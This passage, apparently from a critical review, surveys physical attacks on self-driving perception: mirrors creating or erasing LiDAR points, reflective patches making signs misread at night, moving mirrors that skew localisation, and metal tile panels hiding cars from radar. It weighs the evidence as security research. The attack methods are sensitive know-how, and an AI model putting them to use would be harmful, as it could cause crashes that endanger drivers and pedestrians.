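The errors may be copying mistakes or constants left over from an earlier version. They do not affect the recordings or the fact that the car stopped. The preprint supports its formulas with high values of R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, but the researchers calculated these values from the same drives they used to fit the formulas, so the formulas could still fail on a new drive. The appearance window formula is the most credible of the four because it roughly matches where the car stopped, but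 it comes from only nine configurations at one junction.

### A cluster of points dropped into the scan

Both teams used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to study situations they could not safely test on a road. CARLA's LiDAR treats every surface as diffuse, so a mirror in a simulated street produces no phantom. Both teams had to add the phantoms themselves, and how they did so determines what each simulation can show.

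Yahia and colleagues used their fitted formulas to add phantoms to LiDAR scans. For each scan, their program calculated the mirror's distance, angle and area, then drew a random number to decide whether a phantom appeared. If one did, the program added a compact cloud of points at the position the formulas gave. These points did not follow the pattern of the LiDAR's beams. The program left the rest of the scan unchanged, so real objects behind the mirror remained visible, although a real mirror would have hidden them.

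The simulated car approached a T-junction at just over 25 km/h with a second car behind it. *Research Summary* gives an example in which the program inserted the phantom at 11.0 seconds and the car began emergency braking at 11.2. The car stopped within about a second, and the following car hit it at 12.0. All three configurations in the table above ended in an emergency stop and a collision.

The simulation is weak evidence about mirrors. The formulas behind the phantom are unreliable, for the reasons just given. CARLA's standard agent drove the car, and as shipped it takes the positions of other vehicles from the simulator rather than from LiDAR. The preprint does not name a detector that would have turned the inserted points into an obstacle. In the simulation, a phantom with about 25 points caused the same emergency stop as one with about 200, but on the real car smaller phantoms affected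 the detector very differently from larger ones.

The crash also depended on how closely the second car was following. If both cars were travelling at about 25 km/h, the published times imply that the second car was only two to four metres behind when the braking began, although the researchers write that it kept a safe distance. Almost any sudden stop would end in a collision at that distance. The simulation illustrates how a false alarm could lead to a crash, but it does not measure how likely a mirror is to cause one.

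### A mirror that obeys the optics

Bouferroum and colleagues implemented the method of Nagata and colleagues in the CARLA simulator by adding a second, virtual LiDAR at the mirror image of the real one. The program kept a return from the virtual LiDAR only if the line of sight from that sensor passed through the mirror. It then placed the return along the real sensor's beam, at the full length of the reflected path, and deleted the real returns that the mirror would have blocked. The team took the phantom's brightness from the road recordings. They connected the simulator to Autoware Universe, a later generation of the software used on the Kia, so that the driving stack's decisions moved the car and changed what it sensed next.

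Researchers ran ten drives with the mirror at 45 degrees and ten with it at 60 degrees. In each drive, the car made a right turn past its own reflection. Autoware's planner stopped the car in all 20 drives.

The simulation also included a control that the road tests lacked. With the board in place but its reflection turned off, the car drove on in all 20 drives. At 45 degrees, all 88 of the planner's stop messages listed the phantom as the obstacle. These results show, about as conclusively as a simulation can, that the reflection rather than the board caused the stops.

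The result of twenty out of twenty covers a narrow range of conditions. The ten drives in each group differed only in the timing of the software's start-up, so they are closer to one situation repeated ten times than to ten different situations. All twenty took place at the same simulated junction. The team chose 45 and 60 degrees because at those angles a board could stand clear of the car's braking path and still keep the reflection in view long enough. They ran no simulated drives of this kind at 30 degrees, the angle that made the real car stop late and abruptly.

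The stops were also short. At 45 degrees, the car stood still for a median of 0.88 seconds, and no stop at either angle lasted 2 seconds. The stops ended because less of the reflection fitted within the mirror as the car approached, and CenterPoint's score for the phantom dropped below 0.35. Autoware's tracker then deleted the object and the car moved off, although each scan still contained between 104 and 278 false points.

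The car might have kept waiting if the same software had been arranged differently. In these drives, the tracker received its objects from the CenterPoint detector, so the phantom counted as an obstacle only while CenterPoint recognised it as a car. The analysis of the road recordings used clustering, which does not require recognition, so a planner using clustered objects could continue to treat the remaining points as an obstacle. The team did not run the closed-loop test with clustering, and there is no figure from the Kia to compare with the 0.88 seconds.

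In five further drives at 45 degrees, a second car followed the first and hit it from behind every time. In four drives with the reflection turned off, the cars did not collide. The following car was controlled by a standard model of how drivers keep their distance. It began to react 1.75 seconds after the car in front braked, which is within the range other researchers have measured for drivers facing something unexpected. A car moving at 2 metres per second, about the undisturbed car's slowest speed, travels 3.5 metres before its driver reacts. A more alert driver might well have stopped in time. These would also be low-speed bumps, unlike the "high-speed" collisions that Yahia and colleagues describe from their own simulation at 25 km/h.

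The later team's simulated drives at 20 to 35 km/h come closest to showing what would happen in ordinary town traffic. In most of them, Autoware's tracker reported the phantom as a car. But the planner did not control the vehicle in those drives, so the results don't show whether a car at such speeds would brake for the phantom, or brake soon enough to matter.

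## Tests of reflective sheets, small objects and moving mirrors against LiDAR

The upright mirrors in the Kia tests added false points to the LiDAR's scans. A mirror lying flat on the road mostly removes points, and some detectors mistake the empty patch for a car. Kobayashi and colleagues presented this attack, which they call Shadow Hack, at the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium. It is the closest published match to a reflective object lying on the road.

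### Why a real object leaves a gap

An object on the road blocks laser beams that would otherwise reach the ground behind it. This leaves an area of the point cloud without ground returns, which researchers call the object's shadow. The shadow ends where the lowest beam that clears the object hits the road.

For a sensor at height H and an object of height h whose far side is a distance d away, the length of the gap is

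L = d × h / (H − h)

The Kia's LiDAR sat 2.2 metres above the road. A beam that just clears a 1-metre object 10 metres away has dropped 1.2 metres, or 0.12 metres for every metre forward. It falls the remaining 1 metre over the next 8.3 metres, which is the length of the gap behind the object.

Taller objects leave much longer gaps. An object 1.5 metres tall in the same place leaves a gap of 21 metres, and one taller than the sensor hides the level road behind it to the limit of the LiDAR's range. The gap also widens with distance, because the beams fan out from the sensor.

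*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) describes a method that uses this geometry to check whether a detected object is real. The method calculates where the object's shadow should fall, then examines the points in that area. A car forged with laser light should fail the check because nothing solid is blocking the beams. The Shadow Hack attack instead produces a shadow without an object.

### How a detector comes to see a car in a gap

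Detectors report only objects, although the scans they learn from contain many shadows. Kobayashi and colleagues looked for the cause in KITTI, a public collection of labelled street scans widely used to train detectors. Its labellers could see camera images alongside the LiDAR data and were apparently told to mark every car, even one hidden behind another. Of the 28,242 boxes labelled "car", 332 contain no LiDAR points at all and 2,820 contain ten or fewer.

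Training on such labels rewards a detector for reporting a car where the LiDAR recorded almost nothing, so the only clues are in the surroundings. PointPillars and SECOND-IoU, the two detectors that the attack fooled in simulation, divide the scene into cells and take neighbouring cells into account, so they can respond to a hole in otherwise complete ground. PointRCNN, which never reported a false car, first identifies the individual points that belong to objects and then builds boxes from them, so a hole gives it no points to build a box from.

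The best evidence for this explanation comes from retraining the detector on KITTI with different labels. The researchers relabelled KITTI under a rule similar to that of nuScenes, another driving dataset, which labels only objects with at least some LiDAR points. After retraining, the attack was much less effective. If they removed only the boxes without LiDAR points, they changed little more than 1% of the car labels. The attack also failed against PointPillars models trained on nuScenes and on Lyft, a driving dataset that also labels only objects with LiDAR points, but this comparison alone is weak evidence because the datasets also differ from KITTI in their sensors and streets.

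The geometry also suggests that the detectors did not depend on an accurate shadow. The researchers worked with a LiDAR 1.73 metres above the road. From that height, a car 1.5 metres tall and 10 metres away would leave a gap of about 65 metres. Their artificial gap was only roughly as long as a car, so it resembled an empty KITTI box more than a real car's shadow.

Labelling only visible objects has a drawback. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that a vehicle needs to keep track of a car that briefly disappears behind a lorry, and that labels for hidden cars help a detector learn to do this.

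### Three materials and five LiDARs

The attack depends on a surface that sends almost no light back to the sensor. Kobayashi and colleagues compared mirror sheets with infrared-absorbing cloth and infrared cut film, a window material that blocks most infrared light. They laid each material on the road in front of five LiDARs and recorded ten scans at every metre from 1 to 14 metres. Four of the LiDARs rotate, and the fifth, the Robosense M1, steers its beam with a tiny moving mirror. They measured the removal rate, which is the share of ground points that disappeared compared with bare asphalt.

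The mirror sheet removed 96.5% to 99.8% of the points on average, depending on the sensor. This consistency is what the optics predict, since a mirror redirects the light whatever the laser's exact wavelength. (The researchers attribute the effect to total internal reflection, but that happens inside glass or water. A mirror sheet simply reflects the beam away.)

The other materials were less reliable. The film removed 97.5% of the points for the Velodyne VLP-16 but often less than half for the Hesai QT128. The cloth worked almost perfectly against the VLP-16 but removed less than 10% of the points at most distances for three of the other sensors. Cloth scatters the light it does not absorb, and a sensitive receiver can still detect it.

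The abstract summarises the mirror result as nearly 100% removal at 1 to 14 metres. That range cannot apply to every sensor, because the Ouster OS1-64, which the researchers used for the later tests, has a 45-degree vertical field of view and, mounted at this height, would not detect the road closer than about 4 metres.

Water droplets on the mirror sheet restored many of the ground points missing from the LiDAR scan. The droplets break up the smooth surface and scatter some of the light, so rain weakens the attack. Dirt, damage and bending also disrupt the reflection.

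### Success in simulation

The researchers ran the simulated tests in AWSIM, a simulator made for Autoware, on a map that recreates part of Tokyo. They treated the sheet as a perfect reflector, so it returned no points, and used a computer search to find a gap that caused false detections in PointPillars at as many distances as possible. They then recorded ten scans at each metre from 1 to 30 metres and counted a success whenever the detector reported an object on the empty sheet.

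With the OS1-64, PointPillars detected a false object in every scan from 11 to 21 metres. The range was similar in four other simulated streets, and the success rate was above 90% from 12 to 19 metres in all five. SECOND-IoU, which was not used in the search, detected false objects in nearly every scan from 8 to 23 metres. Moving the vehicle 1.5 metres to either side made little difference, but raising the LiDAR by 30 centimetres changed the range to 15–22 metres.

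The choice of LiDAR mattered more. With the Pandar 40P, the attack worked from 11 to 27 metres. With the VLS-128, which has 128 channels, it worked from 4 to 12 metres and from 21 to 30, but failed between 14 and 18. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the failure to the spacing of the rings that the beams trace on the ground. There, the VLS-128's rings were less than 57 centimetres apart, closer than in the scans used for the search.

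All these rates count any detection with a score above 0.1. This threshold is the software's default, but it is low. Bouferroum and colleagues used 0.35 for the phantom in the Kia recordings, though scores from different detectors are not strictly comparable. A vehicle that ignores weak detections might brake far less often than the success rates suggest, and the paper gives no figures for a stricter threshold.

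It also reports no scans of the same road without the sheet, so it does not directly measure how often the detector would have raised a false alarm anyway. The pattern of results partly makes up for this, because PointPillars detected nothing on the sheet at 9 metres or less, or beyond 23 metres, which would be odd if the street itself were causing the detections.

### The physical test

Outdoors, the researchers laid a mirror sheet in the middle of a road on private property and set up the OS1-64 at five distances from it. They recorded 50 scans at each distance, 250 in all, and ran both detectors on them:

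| Distance | PointPillars | SECOND-IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0% | 0% |
| 10 m | 100% | 98% |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% |
| 20 m | 0% | 12% |
| 25 m | 0% | 0% |

The result at 10 metres is convincing evidence that the effect exists outside the simulator. It is weaker evidence of the success rate, because the LiDAR stood still and the 50 scans at each distance differ only by a little sensor noise, so each detector was effectively tested in five situations.

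Real conditions also reduced the range. In simulation, both detectors reported a car at 15 and 20 metres almost every time, but on the road SECOND-IoU missed it completely at 15 metres and PointPillars at 20. The researchers attribute this to noise in the real data.

Ring spacing may partly explain these results. The OS1-64's beams are about 0.7 degrees apart, so a car-length sheet would interrupt four or five rings if it started 10 metres away, but only one or two if it started 20 metres away. At the longer distance, a small shift could change the gap considerably. That would fit SECOND-IoU's uneven sequence of 98%, 0% and 12% better than a gradual fading of the effect would.

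### Whether a vehicle would brake for the gap

No vehicle drove towards the real sheet, and no planner received the false detections. A rough calculation gives some idea of whether the false car would last long enough to matter. In the first simulated street, it was present from 21 to 11 metres. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, which is seven scans at ten per second. The formulas for the largest upright mirror in the Kia tests give about two scans at the same speed.

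Suppose the planner trusts the detector at once, and the vehicle starts to brake 0.2 seconds after the false car appears and slows by 7 metres per second every second, as in the earlier example. From 30 km/h, it would stop within 7 metres, with the false car still in view, and might remain stopped. From 50 km/h, it would slow to about 35 km/h before the false car vanished. Braking in either case would be dangerous with traffic close behind.

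The box that the detector reports for this false car contains few or no points above the road. Autoware's rule of stopping for unrecognised points should not react to missing ground, so a flat mirror depends on the detector's mistake. An upright mirror can trigger that rule and stop the vehicle even when the detector fails to recognise the phantom. BBValidator, the same team's proposed countermeasure, makes use of the lack of points in the box.

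The effect on sensor fusion depends on how the system combines the sensors' detections. Kobayashi and colleagues simulated an approach from 30 metres away, lasting 80 scans, using PointPillars and the camera detector YOLOv5. PointPillars reported a false car in 33 of the 80 scans, and YOLOv5 reported none. The combined system also reported a false car in 33 scans, because it accepted a car if either detector reported one. A system that required both to agree would have reported no false cars, but it would also miss any real car that either detector missed.

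### Ordinary objects at computed positions

Earlier research had shown that a detector can also miss a real car when a few extra LiDAR points appear near it. In 2021, Zhu, Miao and colleagues described in *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* how to find positions around a car where almost any small object would have this effect. They describe the objects as "with reflective surface", meaning any surface that returns laser light, and one of the objects in their road test was a piece of cardboard.

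The objects in the 2021 study produce correct LiDAR points at their true positions, and the error occurs when the detector processes those points. Nagata and colleagues later summarised the study misleadingly, as showing that highly reflective objects change the brightness and measured distance of LiDAR returns.

The search for positions needs only the detector's output. A program first adds points at many random positions around the car in a recorded scan and notes how far the detector's confidence falls. It repeats this many times and keeps the most damaging sets of positions. It then removes a few positions at a time from each set and discards those whose removal makes little difference to the confidence, until only a handful remain.

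Most of the harmful positions were around the car's edges. Zhu and colleagues suggest that points there distort the outline the detector has learned to recognise. A distant car produces few LiDAR returns, so a few stray points can matter a lot. Adding points at the lowest-scoring positions slightly raised the detector's confidence, which shows that the effect depends on where the points are as well as how many there are.

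The researchers tried the method on 200 KITTI scans with PIXOR, a detector that views the scene from above. In the best setting, it hid the car in 93% of the scans, using about five positions on average. More than half of the successful cases needed only one or two positions. On a separate set of 100 scans, the success rate was 89% against F-PointNet, 74% against PointPillars and 71% against VoxelNet. Shifting the added points by up to 40 centimetres hardly changed the results.

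In the road test, two small drones hovered near a car. The team drove a vehicle with an OS1-64 on its roof towards the car at about 2 metres per second, from 30 metres away to 5. Each drone added only three to five points to a scan. PIXOR missed the car in 88.5% of 801 scans, including nearly all of those at 25 to 30 metres and about 80% of those at 5 to 10 metres, where the car itself returned many more points.

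The team made the approaches from three directions in each of two scenes. At ten scans a second, six such drives would yield about 750 scans, so the team probably drove each combination of direction and scene once. They had calculated the drones' positions from recordings of the same surroundings, and they acknowledge that positions found on one street may not work on another.

The definition of a miss also makes the attack look more effective. Zhu and colleagues counted the car as hidden at any score below 0.7, including a score of 0.69. Even at close range, PIXOR found the car in about one scan in five. Tracking software that retains objects between scans might keep track of the car, but the study tested only the detector.

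The hidden car is still in the point cloud, so a planner that stops for unrecognised clusters could brake for it. The car also blocks beams from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves a gap. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) describes a method that searches the ground for gaps that no detected object explains and treats them as signs of an unidentified obstacle. Shadow Hack complicates this approach by showing that a gap can also appear with nothing solid in front of it.

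The later mirror studies differ more fundamentally because a mirror can remove the object's own points. In the Kia tests, the traffic cone disappeared even from the occupancy grid, while two drones beside a car could not make the car disappear from it.

### A moving mirror and the vehicle's position

A vehicle also uses LiDAR to work out where it is. Many robots do this with SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which software builds a map while tracking the robot's position on it. The software compares each scan with earlier ones and looks for the movement that would make them line up. If the wall ahead is half a metre closer in the new scan, the vehicle has presumably moved half a metre forward. Any error in one step carries over into the next.

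Fixed mirrors do limited harm to SLAM, as Yang and Wang found with their robot, because the reflections stay as still as the walls. Nagata and colleagues therefore used a mirror that swings from side to side in their attack, MirrorDrift. The reflected walls swing with it, and SLAM software can mistake their movement for the vehicle's own. The software usually discards points that jump too far between scans, so only fairly gradual movement causes this error.

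The researchers tested three open-source programs. KISS-ICP uses LiDAR alone, while FAST-LIO2 and GLIM also use an inertial sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. In simulation, they compared a randomly placed mirror with one placed by a search program to affect as many points as possible. Outdoors, they mounted a Hesai AT128 on an electric wheelchair and recorded a run along a set course while someone moved a full-length mirror by hand. They had built a motorised version, but wind made it unstable.

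Their main measure is the typical distance, in metres, between the estimated position and the reference position along the route:

| Program | Simulation, no mirror | Simulation, random position | Simulation, computed position | Outdoor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 0.06 | 0.43 | 3.31 | 6.03 |
| FAST-LIO2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 2.29 | 3.46 |
| GLIM | 0.21 | 0.55 | 2.90 | 4.77 |

An error of 3 metres is about the width of a traffic lane. The researchers cite 0.29 metres as the sideways error at which a car leaves its lane on an urban road. The AT128 is one of the newer LiDARs that give their pulses a signature, but this did not protect it against the mirror.

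The simulation also tested the mirror's two effects separately. The error stayed below 0.25 metres for all three programs when the mirror only blocked the view, but was between 2.2 and 3.3 metres when it only added reflected points, so these points cause nearly all of the error. The argument that movement contributes to the error is plausible, but Nagata and colleagues do not report a run with the same mirror held still, so their results don't show how much.

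The paper gives the outdoor figures as single values without any measure of spread, and it does not state the number of runs or the wheelchair's speed. The reported errors are in the programs' position estimates, which the researchers compared with a reference path based on satellite positioning. Nothing in the description suggests that the wheelchair steered by the false position.

Distance seriously limits this attack against a car on a public road. The simulated mirror stood 1.5 metres from the sensor's path at its closest, and most of the benefit of computing its position was gone once it stood more than 3 metres away. A car is nearly 2 metres wide, so a mirror 1.5 metres from its centre line would be little more than half a metre from its side. Road vehicles can also check LiDAR against satellite positioning, wheel sensors or a map made beforehand, any of which could limit the drift,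 but the study did not test these combinations.

### What the attacks require and how they were tested

The three attacks differ in the knowledge they require and in the part of the driving stack that fails:

| Attack | Knowledge of the target | What fails | Movement in the physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat mirror sheet | Part of the route, the type of LiDAR, the output of a similar detector | The detector reports a car that isn't there | None |
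| Objects near a real car | Scans of the street from a similar LiDAR, the detector's output | The detector misses a real car | Car at about 7 km/h |
| Moving mirror | The route | Localisation | Electric wheelchair, speed not given |

The moving mirror attack requires the least knowledge of the software because, as Bouferroum and colleagues explain, a mirror falsifies the measurements before any program processes them. Attacks computed against a specific detector can fail when that detector changes. Shadow Hack requires an intermediate amount of knowledge. It removes real measurements, as any mirror would, but only detectors trained in a particular way detect a car as a result.

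Unlike the tests on the Kia, none of the three physical tests let the software's mistake brake or steer a vehicle. The two moving platforms only collected data, and the researchers analysed how the software responded to it. The results therefore cannot show whether a planner would have ignored a brief error or whether braking would have ended it.

For Shadow Hack, the most useful missing information is whether commercial detectors have learned to associate gaps in the ground points of a LiDAR scan with cars. Outsiders cannot tell, because operators train their detectors on their own data and mostly don't publish their labelling rules. An operator could find out without a mirror by deleting a patch of ground points from a recorded scan and running the detector on it.

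## Tests of reflective materials against cameras and radar

On a dark road, much of the light that reaches a car's camera comes from the car's own headlights. A traffic sign can therefore look normal by day but quite different to the camera of an approaching car at night.

A retroreflective patch on a road sign sends most of the light that hits it back towards its source. By day, that light comes from the whole sky, and a patch in the sign's own colour looks like part of the sign. At night, the patch reflects the headlight beam back towards the car, and the camera behind the windscreen is close enough to the headlights to receive some of it. The camera then records a bright block across the sign's lettering. A person can usually still read the sign, but a model trained on clean signs may not be able to.

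### Photographs of a stop sign

In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2024) tested red patches on a standard US stop sign. The detector was YOLOv3-tiny, a small general-purpose model that recognises stop signs among other everyday objects. A camera and a motorcycle headlight stood directly in front of the sign, level with its centre. A search program chose the patch positions by painting white rectangles onto a photograph to find where they reduced the detector's confidence most.

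The researchers also photographed the sign without patches:

| Distance | Missed without patches | Missed with patches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0% | 50% |
| 5 m | 15% | 90% |
| 7 m | 45% | 50% |

The patches clearly worked at 3 and 5 metres. At 7 metres they made almost no difference, because the detector already missed the plain sign 45% of the time. It missed the patched sign 50% of the time, a difference of a single photograph if each rate comes from 20 photographs, as in the digital part of the study. At 5 metres and an angle of 30 degrees, the detector missed the patched sign in 65% of cases from one side and 35% from the other, and never missed the plain sign.

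The digital version of the test had predicted miss rates of 25%, 80% and 100% at the three distances, and was badly wrong at 7 metres. Its painted white rectangles were evidently a poor substitute for real reflections.

### Patched signs and moving cars

A longer study, *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025), replaced the white rectangles with a model of how four commercial materials return light. The researchers used Blender, a 3D graphics program that can simulate mirrors but not retroreflectors. They therefore simulated a retroreflector as a mirror that always faces the incoming ray and sends it straight back. They set the mirror's brightness, tint and roughness from product data and photographs of the materials in headlights.

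The search program then looked for patches that minimise

C_night − C_day

where C is the model's confidence in the sign's true meaning, averaged over random changes in lighting and camera angle. A low value means that the model misreads the sign at night but still reads it correctly by day.

In simulation, the computed patches succeeded in at least 80% of trials against most of the models. The two exceptions, both with the stop sign, were one version of the detector Faster R-CNN, where patches succeeded in at most 5% of trials, and one version of YOLOv5, where smaller patches never succeeded and larger ones succeeded in 68% of trials. Patches of random size at random positions succeeded in at most 24% of trials against any model, and never succeeded against several models. A stray piece of reflective tape is therefore much less likely than a computed patch to cause a misreading, though it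 still could.

The researchers then put real patches on a stop sign and a 65 mph speed limit sign and photographed them as night fell. The detector failed on the stop sign in 41.5% of images at 1,170 lux, 85.9% at 900 lux (about 20 minutes before sunset), and 100% at 530 lux. It failed on the speed limit sign in more than 90% of images even at 4,000 lux, which is dimmer than clear daylight (well above 10,000 lux) but still fairly light.

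For the driving tests, the team mounted a camera on the dashboard of a Toyota Yaris and drove towards each sign from 50 to 15 metres away, five times each at 5, 15 and 25 km/h. They tested YOLOv5 and a simpler classifier called SimpleCNN. Both misread or missed the speed limit sign in at least 96% of frames at every distance and speed.

The stop sign results varied more. The abstract gives a success rate of at least 93.4% at 35 metres. Beyond that distance, both models failed at least that often at 5 and 15 km/h, but at 25 km/h SimpleCNN failed in 87% to 94% of frames. Between 15 and 20 metres, the failure rate across the three speeds was 44% to 74% for YOLOv5 and 28% to 78% for SimpleCNN.

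Tsuruoka and colleagues attribute the weaker effect at short range to steep angles, which reduce the light that reaches the patch. The camera's position may also contribute, because the returned beam extends only 2 to 3 degrees from its centre. A camera about a metre from the headlights would be about 1 degree off the beam's centre at 50 metres but nearly 4 degrees off at 15 metres, where it should receive much less of the returned light.

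Recognising a sign late may still be useful. Under the braking assumptions used for the mirror tests, a car at 50 km/h needs about 17 metres to stop. If the software accepts a single good frame at 20 metres, the car can just stop at the sign by braking hard, but if it needs several good frames in a row, the car will probably overrun the sign.

The driving results also don't include error rates for the same signs without patches. The plain signs caused no errors at 15 metres, but the 2024 study found that the rate of missed plain signs rises quickly with distance. Some of the failures at 40 or 50 metres may have occurred simply because the sign was small in the image.

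Road signs are already retroreflective, so a patch stands out only if it returns noticeably more light than the sheeting around it, or light of a different tint. Yet Tsuruoka and colleagues describe a normal sign's surface as diffuse. If their test signs had diffuse faces, the patches would have stood out more than they would on a real road.

### The sign readers in two production cars

The strongest evidence in the 2025 study comes from tests of the factory-fitted sign readers in two 2024 models, a Toyota Yaris and a Nissan e-Note. The researchers drove each car at 5 km/h past a Japanese 30 km/h sign, 20 times with the patch and 20 times without it. The Yaris recognised the plain sign in 95% of runs and the patched one in 40%. The e-Note's rate fell from 90% to 25%.

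In the researchers' examples, the Yaris's display stayed at 50 km/h and the e-Note's showed 60. The e-Note's error is worse because 60 is double the true limit of 30.

A car at 5 km/h takes 36 seconds to cover 50 metres, so both systems had much longer to read the sign than they would in traffic. Production systems probably also store each detection briefly, which helps when only some frames are bad. The patch still worked, presumably because it stays bright in the headlights for most of the approach.

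The test recorded only what each car displayed after it passed the sign. Tsuruoka and colleagues argue that a misread sign immediately affects speed control, but they ran no closed-loop test to see whether a car would run a patched stop sign or speed up for a misread limit. They explain that two major open-source driving programs, Apollo and Autoware, have no built-in sign recognition, and that the equivalent function in a third, openpilot, is still unstable.

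The consequences would also depend on the vehicle. Tsuruoka and colleagues cite a survey in which 12 of 13 major manufacturers relied only on cameras to read signs. Robotaxi operators such as Waymo keep detailed maps of the areas they serve, so a vehicle whose camera misses a stop sign may still have the sign on its map.

### A patch of reflected sunlight

An attacker can change a sign's appearance without touching it by reflecting sunlight onto it with a mirror. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) developed this attack in *RFLA* because earlier attacks with projectors and lasers worked poorly in daylight. They used a search program to choose the shape, colour and position of the patch of light, aiming to minimise an image classifier's confidence in the correct answer.

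In the digital tests, the program drew coloured shapes on 200 photographs of stop signs. One classifier misread every altered sign. Another misread 68.5% of signs with a triangle and 97.5% of those with a hexagon. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hexagons worked better because they cover more of the sign.

The physical test was much smaller and involved no vehicle. The researchers printed six pictures from a general image collection, not traffic signs, cast light in eight colours onto each and photographed the results from 2 metres away. The classifiers misclassified 39 of the 48 photographs (81.25%) with sunlight and 42 with a torch. The paper also shows photographs of a stop sign in reflected light, with the classifier's outputs, but gives no success rate for them.

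The digital results probably overstate what a mirror can do. The program blends a colour into the image and replaces up to 70% of the original pixel value, so it can turn a white letter dark blue. Reflected light only adds to the light already on the sign, so it cannot darken anything directly, though the camera may reduce its exposure and darken the rest of the picture. In the physical test, Wang and colleagues allowed for the colours that reflected light produces, but they still computed the patterns on digital images.

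The sun also moves, by up to a quarter of a degree per minute, and the light reflected by a fixed mirror moves with it. On a sign 10 metres from the mirror, the patch of light drifts about 4 centimetres per minute and crosses a 75-centimetre-wide stop sign in about 17 minutes. Because the sun is half a degree across, the edges of the patch are also blurred over about 9 centimetres. A computed shape would soon lose its position and outline unless someone kept adjusting the mirror. A glass façade can throw light on a sign by accident, but the patch would be just as short-lived and have no computed shape.

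The more recent mirror studies by Yahia and colleagues and by Bouferroum and colleagues concern LiDAR, so they don't show how a car's camera system would respond to reflected sunlight.

### Metal surfaces and radar

Metal reflects radio waves for much the same reason that a mirror's silvering reflects light. The incoming wave moves electrons near the surface, and they emit a second wave that cancels the first inside the metal and forms the reflection outside it. At car-radar frequencies, the cancellation takes less than a thousandth of a millimetre of metal, so even foil is practically opaque to radar.

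A smooth metal plate returns a strong echo if it faces the radar. If it is tilted, most of the wave goes elsewhere. Real metal is not a perfect mirror, and Zhu, Miao and colleagues, in *TileMask*, a study from 2023, describe the strength of the echo as

A_r = ε A_i exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

Here A_i is the amplitude of the transmitted wave, A_r is the amplitude of the echo, and θ is the angle between the direction of mirror reflection and the direction back to the radar. The constant ε depends on the tile's material and area, and σ depends on its material. Tilting the tile by 10 degrees turns the reflected wave by 20 degrees, so a small tilt can weaken the echo considerably.

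The back of a car has many small surfaces at different angles, which produce radar echoes of different strengths. These echoes combine into a map of signal strength by distance and direction. The detector in the TileMask study, a neural network called RODNet, learned to recognise cars from patterns in such maps. If the echoes change strength in the right places, the pattern no longer resembles a car, even though the car still reflects radio waves.

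The TileMask objects are panels of small metal tiles, each tilted at its own angle. To find which parts of the car mattered most, the researchers calculated how RODNet's confidence would change if the echo from each small surface disappeared or rose to its maximum. The important surfaces clustered in a few areas, mostly near the surfaces with the strongest echoes, so two small panels could cover them.

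In the road test, the panels were on the back of a parked Honda saloon. Together they covered 0.06 square metres, about the area of a sheet of A4 paper. The researchers drove a second car, with the radar on its front, towards the Honda from 20 metres away to 2 metres, ten times in each of four locations. RODNet detected the Honda in 95% of 2,243 radar frames without the panels and in 7% of 2,316 frames with them.

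The radar never detected the car with panels at distances above 8 metres, and below that it detected it in 20% of frames. Under the same braking assumptions as before, a car can stop within 8 metres only from about 33 km/h or less. At higher speeds, a car relying on this radar alone would detect the car with panels too late to prevent a crash.

The panels also worked beyond the exact case they were designed for:

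| Test | Frames in which the detector missed the target |
|---|---|
| Same panels on a different saloon, on the road | 88% |
| Same panels on an SUV, in simulation | 38% |
| Same panels, three other radar detectors | 50% to 72% |
| New panels carried by a pedestrian, on the road | 95% |

Without any panels, RODNet missed the pedestrian in 11% of frames.

Ordinary pieces of metal had much less effect. When the researchers put two flat metal boards on the car at random angles, the detector missed the car in 7% of frames, compared with 5% without the boards. Computing the boards' size, position and angle raised the figure to 30%. A metal sign or toolbox on the back of a van is therefore unlikely to hide the van from this kind of detector by chance.

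The test car only carried the radar, and the researchers evaluated only the detector's output. They also assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector, although results with other detectors suggest that partial knowledge may be enough.

### Why the sensors respond differently

Cameras, LiDAR and radar use different waves, and their software analyses different features, such as colour in an image, the position of points in a LiDAR scan, and the strength of an echo in a radar map.

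The table shows the effects that the optics predict for four objects. Most of these combinations have no published road test:

| Object | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroreflective patch on a sign | Bright in headlights, ordinary by day | Strong return at the correct distance | Mainly the metal plate of the sign |
| Patch of sunlight on a sign | Changed colour and brightness | Little or no change | No change |
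| Matt-painted metal panel, tilted | Ordinary panel | Points at the correct position | Weak echo or none |
| Silvered mirror | Image of another part of the scene | Phantom or missing points | Probably also a mirror |

The silvered mirror comes closest to producing a false detection in LiDAR, radar and cameras alike. Its coating is a metal film, so it should reflect radar as well as light, and a radar phantom would appear at the same place as the LiDAR phantom. But a car radar has a wide beam, and a small mirror intercepts only a fraction of it, so the phantom's echo could easily be too faint to register. The camera would also show a car in the mirror, although the frame and surroundings might reveal that it was a reflection.

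### One object against three sensors

The TileMask team later designed an object that misleads cameras, LiDAR and radar, described in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024). The object, a piece of cardboard with metal foil and a printed colour pattern, uses a separate mechanism for each sensor. The pattern disturbs the camera's detector. The board either adds points to the LiDAR scan by returning laser pulses or blocks points that would otherwise be there. The foil deflects radar waves away from the receiver.

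The radar part works on a different principle from TileMask. Radar software often discards echoes below a threshold, which it sets from the level of background noise. A low threshold causes false alarms from trees and lamp posts, and a high one causes the radar to miss real objects. The foil only has to deflect enough of the signal to bring the car's echo below the threshold. This may be why a flat sheet can work here, although flat boards did poorly against RODNet, which relies on a pattern to detect objects.

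The researchers tested the attack on a real vehicle and in simulators. They report that two small objects that drones could carry continuously hid a vehicle from the combined detection system. In tests with Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, they found that the attack could lead to a collision.

How a vehicle combines its sensors affects how much an attacker must do to fool it. Some systems let each sensor detect objects separately and then merge the results. In others, one sensor selects the regions that the rest examine, so the other sensors may never check an object that the first one misses. The study includes a method for estimating how much a system depends on each sensor, which could reveal this weakness before the vehicle goes on the road.

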